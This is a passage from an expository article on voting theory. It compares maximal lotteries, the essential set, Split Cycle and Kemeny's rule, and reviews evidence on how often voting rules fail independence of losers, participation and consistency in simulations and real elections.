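2. Add the same number of voters with exactly the reverse ballots, plus a small fixed group in which *x* is the Condorcet winner. The copies and the reversed ballots cancel, so *x* now wins for certain.
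3. The reversed voters favour *p* over *x*, and with enough copies they outweigh the small group. Taken together, the newcomers would have done better by staying at home, which violates participation.

In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandt lists Arrow's theorem as a third impossibility that becomes a characterisation of maximal lotteries when rules can return lotteries.

### The essential set

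The essential set contains every candidate with a positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. Used as a choice rule, it makes all these candidates tied winners, whatever the sizes of their probabilities. It is a Condorcet rule because, when there is a Condorcet winner, no other candidate has a positive probability.

It also satisfies independence of losers. The proof is simple when the number of voters is odd, because there is then only one maximal lottery. A loser has zero probability in that lottery, so the lottery remains maximal when the loser leaves. It is still the only maximal lottery, so the set of winners stays the same.

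With an even number of voters, one must also check that removing a loser *x* doesn't produce new winners. A standard result about such games guarantees that some maximal lottery *p* has a positive expected margin over *x*. Let *q* be any lottery that is maximal after *x* leaves. If a small enough share of *q* is mixed into *p*, the mixture still beats *x* and loses to no one else. The mixture was therefore maximal before *x* left, so every candidate with a positive probability in *q* was already a winner.

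In the 13-voter election, the essential set contains all three candidates, and no smaller set of winners would pass the test because of the majority cycle. In the 11-voter election, the essential set excludes *c*, whom every voter ranks below *b*, while the crude rule that ties everyone when there is no Condorcet winner includes *c*.

Maximal lotteries are consistent, but the essential set is not. In the 53-voter election, the essential set contains all three candidates in the first district and only *a* in the second. So *a* wins in both districts, yet only *c* wins in the merged electorate. The impossibility theorem applies again when a tie replaces the probabilities.

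### Split Cycle

Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit proposed, usually leaves fewer candidates tied. It works in three steps:

1. In every majority cycle, mark the majority or majorities with the smallest margin.
2. Discard every marked majority. Each remaining majority counts as a defeat.
3. Elect every candidate whom nobody defeats.

The rule always selects at least one winner. If every candidate were defeated, tracing the defeats backwards would eventually give a cycle. But the rule would have discarded the weakest majority in that cycle, so that majority could not count as a defeat.

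In the 13-voter election, Split Cycle discards the majority for *c* over *a*. Candidate *a* then defeats *b*, *b* defeats *c*, and *a* is the only winner. If *b* leaves, *c* defeats *a*, so the rule fails independence of losers. Holliday and Pacuit argue for requiring a weaker condition.

Coherent IIA weakens Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose *x* defeats *y* in one election, and every voter ranks *x* and *y* in the same order in a second election. If the margins in the second election differ only because other candidates have left or because majorities between other pairs have shrunk or disappeared, then *x* must still defeat *y*. Such changes cannot create or strengthen a cycle, so they give no new reason to doubt the defeat.

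Split Cycle passes this test in the 13-voter election. If *c* leaves, *a* still defeats *b*, and if *a* leaves, *b* still defeats *c*. If *b* leaves, *c* now defeats *a*, which the condition allows because it requires existing defeats to remain but lets the winners change. If ranking one candidate above another counts as a defeat, Kemeny's rule fails the test, since it ranks *a* above *c* but reverses them when *b* leaves.

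Holliday and Pacuit proved that Split Cycle produces at least as many defeats as any other rule that satisfies Coherent IIA and five standard axioms, which include treating all voters alike, treating all candidates alike, and always leaving someone undefeated. The 13-voter election illustrates the argument. Suppose *c* defeats *a* under such a rule. By Coherent IIA, *c* must still defeat *a* if the other two majorities shrink until all three margins equal 1. The cycle is then balanced, so by symmetry *a* also defeats *b* and *b* defeats *c*, and nobody is undefeated. Every rule that satisfies the axioms must therefore leave *a* undefeated in the original election.

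This result alone does not rule out less decisive rules, such as one where no candidate defeats another. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) adds two axioms that leave only Split Cycle. One requires that a majority for *x* over *y* count as a defeat if no majority cycle contains both. The other requires that if *y* does not defeat *x*, adding a voter who ranks *x* above *y* cannot make *y* defeat *x*.

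### Immunity to spoilers

Coherent IIA and the basic axioms also imply immunity to spoilers. If *a* wins without *b* and beats *b* head to head, then *a* must remain among the winners when *b* runs and loses. *b* cannot defeat *a*, because under these axioms a candidate can defeat another only with a majority. Nor can any other candidate defeat *a*, because that defeat would still hold without *b*, and *a* wins without *b*.

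The condition never applies in the 13-voter election, but it does in the four-candidate election, where *a* wins without *b* and beats *b* by 9 votes. With *b* running, Split Cycle discards the majorities for *d* over *a* and for *c* over *d*. Nobody then defeats *a* or *d*, so *a* still wins but ties with *d*. If the tie-break picks *d*, *a* loses the office because *b* ran, even though Split Cycle itself is immune to spoilers.

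### Ties still have to be broken

The same problem affects the essential set. Suppose officials draw lots among the three tied candidates in the 13-voter election, and *a* wins. If *b* had not run, *c* would have won. This doesn't violate independence of losers, because *b* was one of the tied winners before the draw, even though *b* did not take office. No tie-breaking method can prevent this kind of complaint, which applies to any single winner of a cycle.

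Holliday and Pacuit reply that ties are an ordinary part of democracy. Nobody concludes that majority rule is broken when two candidates split the vote evenly. This argument is convincing for a perfectly balanced cycle, but in the 13-voter election a three-way tie discards information that Kemeny's rule, Split Cycle and the maximal lottery all use.

The size of the tied sets depends on the number of candidates. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated elections with 501 voters, treating every possible tally of ballots as equally likely. With five candidates, the maximal lottery had one certain winner in about 75 per cent of elections, and in the rest it almost always divided the probability among three candidates. With 21 candidates, it gave 2.9 candidates a chance of winning on average, and five or more in 21 per cent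 of elections.

### Should chance decide?

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a US president by lottery would be highly controversial and that many people would see it as a failure of democracy. They suggest using lotteries for small, repeated decisions, such as where coworkers go for lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. The probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time, without any random draw.

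Randomness has a precedent in politics, since ancient Athens chose many officials by lot. A maximal lottery is much less random than that, because a Condorcet winner always wins whenever there is one. Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen recommended the method for practical use in 2010 and judged it probably easier to implement than instant-runoff voting. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover were more cautious in 1992. They considered the lottery perfectly fair but thought public opinion would have to decide whether so much reliance on chance was acceptable.

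A lottery can also elect a candidate whom hardly anyone prefers to one of the others. Suppose 49 voters cast cab, 48 cast abc and three cast bca. Although 97 of the 100 voters prefer *a* to *b*, the majorities form a cycle, so *b* has some chance of winning. If the lottery ignores the size of majorities, that chance is one in three. The maximal lottery gives *b* only a 4 per cent chance and gives *c*, the Kemeny winner, 94 per cent. Whether a 4 per cent chance of electing *b* is tolerable depends on the stakes, and in a presidential election most people would surely prefer Kemeny's rule.

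Another objection is to Condorcet's principle itself, since everyone may prefer a random choice to the Condorcet winner. Suppose three people must choose one of themselves as leader or have no leader. Each values being leader at 1, having no leader at 0.2, and having someone else as leader at 0. All three rank themselves first and "no leader" second, so "no leader" beats each person by 2 to 1. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery selects it for certain. Yet all three would prefer to draw a leader at random, which would give each an expected value of 1/3 instead of 0.2.

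This is a real drawback, but every Condorcet rule shares it, including Kemeny's. A rule that uses only rankings cannot do better in every case. If each person valued having no leader at 0.9, the ballots would be the same, but drawing a leader at random would make all three worse off. To distinguish the two cases, voters would have to report how strongly they hold their preferences, which would give them a reason to exaggerate.

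## How often the failures occur: calculations, simulations and real ballots

A proof that a rule can fail a requirement does not show whether it fails in one election in ten or one in a million. Researchers estimate the frequency in three ways:

- They calculate an exact probability, by treating certain elections as equally likely and counting those in which the failure occurs. This works only with simple assumptions and few candidates.
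- They have a computer draw random ballots from a model of voters. Simulation can handle many candidates, but the answer depends on the model.
- They apply the rule to ballots that people really cast. This needs no model, but the data are limited, and many voters rank only some of the candidates.

The two main studies of Condorcet rules did not test Kemeny's rule, so their simulated failure rates may not hold for it. A few of their other results do apply, because they follow from properties that Kemeny's rule shares with the rules tested.

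### Counting elections as points

An election with three candidates can be treated as a point whose six coordinates are the numbers of ballots with each ranking, as in Young's proof about scoring rules. With the rankings in alphabetical order, the 13-voter election is (6, 0, 0, 5, 2, 0), one of 8,568 possible points for 13 voters. A condition such as "*a* beats *b*" is a linear inequality in these six numbers. The elections with a particular majority cycle are therefore the whole-number points inside a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

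More voters make the polytope larger without changing its shape. The French mathematician Eugène Ehrhart showed in 1962 that the number of whole-number points in such a growing polytope follows a polynomial, or several polynomials that take turns. For three candidates and an odd number *n* of voters, the counts are

elections with a majority cycle = (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1)(*n* + 3)(*n* + 5)(*n* + 7)/1920

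all elections = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 5)/120

With 13 voters, 504 of the 8,568 elections (5.9 per cent) have a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the share approaches 1/16, or 6.25 per cent.

Four candidates allow 24 kinds of ballot, so the polytopes have far more dimensions. In *Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections* (2017), Bruns, Ichim and Söger handled them with the program Normaliz. With very many voters, a Condorcet winner exists with probability 1717/2048, or 83.8 per cent, a value William Gehrlein had found earlier. The remaining 16.2 per cent of elections have none. Five candidates would require 120 dimensions, which researchers in 2019 expected to remain out of reach for years.

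### Five models of voters

Both studies of Condorcet rules used the same five models:

- **Impartial culture:** each voter picks a ranking at random, and all rankings are equally likely.
- **Impartial anonymous culture:** every possible tally of ballots is equally likely, as in the calculations above.
- **Urn model:** each voter draws a ranking from an urn and puts it back with ten more copies, so later voters tend to agree with earlier ones.
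- **Spatial model:** voters and candidates are random points in a square, and voters prefer the candidates nearest to them.
- **Mallows model:** this is the model from the statistical argument for Kemeny's rule, with *p* = 0.556, so each further swap away from the true ranking makes a ballot 0.8 times as likely.

Few researchers think impartial culture or impartial anonymous culture describes real voters. Both produce many close contests, so researchers usually treat them as worst cases.

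The spatial and Mallows models err in the other direction, because they almost guarantee a Condorcet winner when there are many voters. Under the Mallows model, the majority between each pair of candidates then almost always agrees with the true ranking. In the square, the candidate nearest the centre beats every rival. The centre is on that candidate's side of the line halfway between the two, so more than half of the square, and of the voters, is on that side too. A low failure rate in these models is therefore weak evidence about real electorates.

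### When losing candidates leave

Brandt, Geist and Strobel measured how often removing one or more losers can change the set of winners. They tested Borda's rule and four Condorcet rules: Copeland's, maximin, Young's and Dodgson's. Young's rule elects the candidate who becomes a Condorcet winner after the fewest voters are removed. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who becomes one after the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots.

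For maximin with four candidates, they calculated that the failure rate approaches 331/2048, or about 16.2 per cent, as the electorate grows, if all tallies are equally likely. This is exactly the probability that there is no Condorcet winner, which follows from Grofman's argument. In a large electorate, exact ties almost never occur, so maximin elects a single candidate. That candidate is certain to remain the winner when losers withdraw only if it is the Condorcet winner. The same reasoning applies to Kemeny's rule, so it has the same limit under this model.

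Similar reasoning gives minimum failure rates for two rules outside the Condorcet family. Bruns and colleagues calculated that when a Condorcet winner exists, plurality elects it 74.3 per cent of the time and plurality with a top-two runoff 91.2 per cent. In all the remaining elections, some set of losers could change the result by leaving.

| Rule | Elections in which departing losers can change the result (four candidates, all tallies equally likely) |
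|---|---|
| Copeland | about 9% |
| Kemeny, maximin | 16.2% |
| Plurality with a runoff | at least 23.6% |
| Borda | about 33% |
| Plurality | at least 37.7% |

The figures for Copeland's and Borda's rules come from simulations with 1,000 voters, and the others are limits for very large electorates. Copeland's rule fails least often because it often produces a tie, which leaves fewer losers whose removal could change the result.

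In smaller electorates, ties between candidates have a large effect. With six candidates, Copeland's rule failed in 44 per cent of simulated elections with 50 voters but in 26 per cent with 51, because pairs of candidates can tie only when the number of voters is even. Failures are more common with more candidates. With 50 or 51 voters and up to ten candidates, the highest rates were 84 per cent for Borda's rule, 63 per cent for Copeland's and 59 per cent for the other three.

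The rates depended at least as much on the model as on the rule. With four candidates and 1,000 voters, the urn model gave rates between 4 and 23 per cent across the rules. Under the Mallows model, the rates fell towards zero as the number of voters grew. The same happened in the spatial model, except under Borda's rule, where the rate never fell below 20 per cent. Kemeny's rate must also fall towards zero in both models, because large electorates in them almost always have a Condorcet winner.

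Brandt, Geist and Strobel then tested the rules on real data. Among 314 sets of complete rankings in the PrefLib library, Borda's rule failed 17 times, Copeland's three times, and maximin, Young's and Dodgson's rules once each. A second data set contained about 11 million four-candidate elections that other researchers had constructed from Netflix users' film ratings. Only 54,650 of these, or 0.5 per cent, had no Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule failed in about 4,400 of them and the other Condorcet rules in about 18,470. Borda's rule failed in 54,620, and it can also fail when there is a Condorcet winner.

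The same study found that maximin rarely elects a Condorcet loser, which weakens one argument for preferring Kemeny's rule to maximin. With four candidates, a large electorate and all tallies equally likely, maximin elects a Condorcet loser in about six of every 10,000 elections. It never did so in the PrefLib or Netflix data, whereas plurality would have elected a Condorcet loser in 12 of the 314 PrefLib elections.

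### When one voter stays at home

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions Using Ehrhart Theory*, estimated how often at least one voter would have got a winner they preferred by not voting. They tested six Condorcet rules, chosen partly because a computer can find the winner quickly. Kemeny's rule was not one of them. "Tideman's rule" in their study elects the candidate whose defeats have the smallest total margin, and is different from ranked pairs.

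The table gives the highest rate found for any number of voters, up to 1,000 voters with four candidates and 200 voters with 30 candidates.

| Rule | 4 candidates, impartial culture | 4 candidates, spatial | 30 candidates, impartial culture | 30 candidates, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Baldwin | 3.9% | 0.4% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Nanson | 3.6% | 0.4% | 34.9% | 2.4% |
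| Maximin | 1.0% | 0.1% | 28.0% | 2.3% |
| Tideman | 0.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 2.4% |
| Copeland | 7.0% | 0.9% | 31.2% | 4.3% |

With four candidates, every rule except Copeland's had a failure rate below 4 per cent in all five models. With 30 candidates and random ballots, most of the rules failed far more often. Black's rule was the exception, because it uses Borda's rule when there is no Condorcet winner. With so many candidates there rarely is one, and Borda's rule never fails in this way.

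For any fixed number of candidates, the rates fall towards zero as the electorate grows. One ballot changes each margin by only 1, so it can affect the winner only if the margins are already close to producing a different one. In most of the models, the rates for four candidates peaked at 30 voters or fewer. The failure is therefore mainly a concern for committees. A large enough group of like-minded voters could still affect the winner of a big election, but the study did not cover groups.

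One of the study's arguments can be adapted to Kemeny's rule. Suppose *x* is the Condorcet winner when everyone votes, and one voter who prefers *y* to *x* stays home. The margin of *x* over *y* then rises by 1, and *x* still beats or ties every other candidate. If a ranking had *y* first, moving *x* to the top would bring the ranking closer to the remaining ballots, so *y* cannot be a Kemeny winner. A single voter can therefore gain by staying home under Kemeny's rule only if there is no Condorcet winner when that voter takes part.

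Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel examined 315 sets of complete rankings in PrefLib and found four in which a voter could have gained by abstaining under at least one of the rules. None of the four involved maximin or Tideman's rule.

### When one electorate becomes two

The most detailed estimates of how often failures occur when electorates are merged are for instant-runoff voting, which is not a Condorcet rule. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) derived the exact inequalities that determine when the ballots of a three-candidate election can be divided into two groups so that the same candidate wins in both groups but loses the full election. If all tallies are equally likely, such a division exists in 191/768, or 24.9 per cent, of large elections.

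Real elections gave similar results. A suitable division existed in 17 of 115 elections with three candidates (14.8 per cent). When McCune and Wilson added elections with more candidates, reduced to the last three by the instant-runoff count, the total was 86 of 352 (24.4 per cent). The division is impossible when one candidate has a majority of first places, because that candidate must also have a majority in at least one group. Among the elections in the larger set without such a candidate, the rate was 41 per cent.

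In the 2022 election for Alaska's Senate District E, Cathy Giessel won, and Roselynn Cacy came last on first places and went out first. Yet McCune and Wilson found a division in which Cacy wins both groups:

| | Cacy's first places | Giessel's first places | Holland's first places | Eliminated | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 1,440 | 1,439 | 2,605 | Giessel | Cacy 2,879, Holland 2,605 |
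| Group two | 4,081 | 4,214 | 2,930 | Holland | Cacy 4,322, Giessel 4,214 |
| All ballots | 5,521 | 5,653 | 5,535 | Cacy | Giessel 7,883, Holland 5,953 |

Earlier studies had found the paradox in about 0.02 per cent of elections. They drew two electorates at random and checked whether merging them changed a shared winner, whereas McCune and Wilson searched for a way to divide the voters that would produce the paradox. McCune and Wilson defend this method by arguing that a losing candidate who can point to two such groups has a reasonable complaint. But the complaint is weak if the groups are hypothetical. Every Giessel voter in Cacy's first group ranked Cacy second, and no real district looks like that. The 0.02 per cent figure is a better guide for districts with fixed boundaries.

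McCune and Wilson leave Condorcet rules to future work, so there is no comparable figure for Kemeny's rule. The frequency of elections without a Condorcet winner is not an upper bound on the frequency of this kind of failure. In the 53-voter election, *a* is the Kemeny winner in both districts, but the merged electorate has a different Condorcet winner, *c*.

They also say the paradox is why local offices cannot count an instant-runoff election separately and add up the results. But a rule can have the paradox without this counting problem. Kemeny's rule also violates winner consistency, yet each polling station could publish its pairwise table, and the sum of the tables would be enough to find the Kemeny ranking.

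### How far a ranking moves

Counting failures gives a small change in the ranking the same weight as a complete reversal. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) instead measure the size of the change. They remove each candidate in turn, apply the rule again, and count the pairs of remaining candidates whose order has changed. The score is 1 minus the average share of pairs that change, so a score of 1 means that no removal changes the order of the remaining candidates.

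In the 13-voter election, Kemeny's rule scores 2/3, because only removing *b* reverses the order of the other two candidates. Borda's rule scores 1/3, because removing either *b* or *c* reverses the order of the remaining two.

Sana and colleagues applied the measure to 1,070 Scottish council elections and to simulated ballots. They compared Borda's rule, plurality, two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates, and single transferable vote, the multi-winner form of instant-runoff voting that Scotland uses. Borda's rule most often had the highest score. It also did best on a second measure, which is highest when the ranking goes against no majority.

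They did not test any Condorcet rule, which limits what one can conclude about Borda's. In the 2022 election in Renfrewshire's second ward, for example, Borda's rule scored 0.93 for stability, plurality 0.80 and single transferable vote 0.73. Borda's ranking agreed with every majority, so the majorities formed no cycle. Barring exact ties, Kemeny's rule would have returned the same ranking and scored 1, because removing candidates would not have changed the order of the rest. Whenever the majorities form a complete ranking, Kemeny's rule gets the top score on both measures.

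### Real elections without a Condorcet winner

For Kemeny's rule, the most useful real-world figure is how often there is no Condorcet winner, since it can fail independence of losers only in those elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted them in several large collections of ranked ballots:

| Elections | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004–2024, and American Psychological Association, 1998–2021 | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
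| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and mayors, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |

In total, 16 of the 1,936 elections (0.8 per cent) had no Condorcet winner. This is about a twentieth of the rate for four candidates when all tallies are equally likely, although these elections had between five and seven candidates on average. It is also close to the rate at which Kemeny's rule failed in these elections, since in any of the 16 with a single Kemeny winner, removing some set of losers would have changed the result.

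The two American exceptions both had a three-way cycle at the top:

| Election | Majorities | Kemeny ranking of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland school board, District 4, 2022 | Hutchinson beats Resnick by 299, Resnick beats Manigo by 557, Manigo beats Hutchinson by 46 | Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo |
| Minneapolis city council, Ward 2, 2021 | Arab beats Gordon by 225, Gordon beats Worlobah by 73, Worlobah beats Arab by 15 | Arab, Gordon, Worlobah |

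Oakland's margins have the same pattern as those of the 13-voter election, with Hutchinson as *a*, Resnick as *b* and Manigo as *c*. Officials first declared Resnick the winner, then found a counting error and announced that Hutchinson had won under instant-runoff voting. Kemeny's rule also elects Hutchinson, but if Resnick had not run, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson.

In Minneapolis, instant-runoff voting elected Worlobah, but Kemeny's rule would have elected Arab. If Gordon had not run, Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić also list Worlobah as the maximin winner, but the margins they report make Arab the winner, whose only head-to-head loss is by 15 votes.

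The Scottish exceptions were in 14 wards: one in Glasgow in 2007; one each in Angus, Dumfries and Galloway, Fife, North Ayrshire, Renfrewshire and the Scottish Borders in 2012; one each in Glasgow and North Lanarkshire in 2017; and one each in Aberdeenshire, Angus, Argyll and Bute, Dumfries and Galloway, and West Dunbartonshire in 2022. Most of the Scottish contests filled several seats, so they are a less direct guide to elections with one winner.

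Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022 followed the same pattern as Burlington's mayoral election under instant-runoff voting. Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but went out first, and Mary Peltola won, although Begich would have beaten her if Sarah Palin had not run. But Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) studied 182 elections in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* and rarely observed the theoretical weaknesses of instant-runoff voting. McCune and Wilson cite rates from that study of 2.2 per cent for the spoiler effect and 0.5 per cent for the no-show paradox in elections where no candidate had a majority of first places. Over all elections, the rates are about 1 per cent or less. Kemeny's rule would therefore have prevented few spoilers in American public elections so far.

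### Incomplete ballots and safe seats

Many voters do not rank every candidate, which makes the majorities uncertain. In Electowiki's *2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 city council election*, the votes for each pair in the cycle total 8,422 for Arab and Gordon, 8,093 for Worlobah and Arab, and only 7,343 for Gordon and Worlobah. At least 1,079 voters therefore expressed a preference between Arab and Gordon but none between Gordon and Worlobah. Electowiki puts Worlobah's lead over Arab at 19 votes, compared with Todd and Volić's 15. Either lead is so small that fuller ballots could have removed the cycle or, in other elections, created one.

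Researchers can try to fill in the missing preferences. *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) analyzes three-candidate elections using both the original ballots and a version in which ballots with only one name are completed in proportion to the others. Completing the ballots makes real data easier to compare with simulations, but it assumes that voters who stopped after one name would have ranked the rest much as other voters did.

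Safe seats also keep the count of cycles low. In McCune and Wilson's data from 2025, 144 of the 352 elections had a candidate with a majority of first places once only three remained, and such a candidate beats both of the others. The choice of rule matters in close three-way races, which are much rarer. The absence of cycles in Australia is not conclusive, because even if one election in 110 had no Condorcet winner, a sample of 328 would include none of these elections about 5 per cent of the time.

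The candidates in these elections decided to run under voting rules other than Kemeny's. Under Kemeny's rule, parties might nominate extra candidates in the hope of changing the result, so failures could be more frequent than in these elections. Their opportunities would be limited, however, because when there is a Condorcet winner, a new candidate can affect who wins only by beating or tying that winner head to head.

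### Small groups and long lists

Condorcet winners are less common outside public elections. Todd and Volić examined 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. They found a Condorcet winner in 73.6 per cent of the polls, and these polls averaged nine options and 33 ballots.

The size of the electorate seems to explain much of the difference. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports that Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found a Condorcet winner in 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300. Some of the small polls without a Condorcet winner may have had a tie between two leading options rather than a cycle, since ties are common when few people vote.

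Committees, search engines and laboratories may combine only a few rankings of a long list. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) includes 480 elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters each, generated from many different models. Of these, 264, or 55 per cent, had a Condorcet winner. Some models almost always produced one, while only one election drawn from impartial culture did. Even so, in 449 of the 480, the winner under Copeland's rule scored at least 90 out of a possible 99, so one candidate usually beat nearly all the others.

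The low failure rates in public elections therefore do not apply to these uses. When there are many items and few rankings, removing one item may well change which item comes first.
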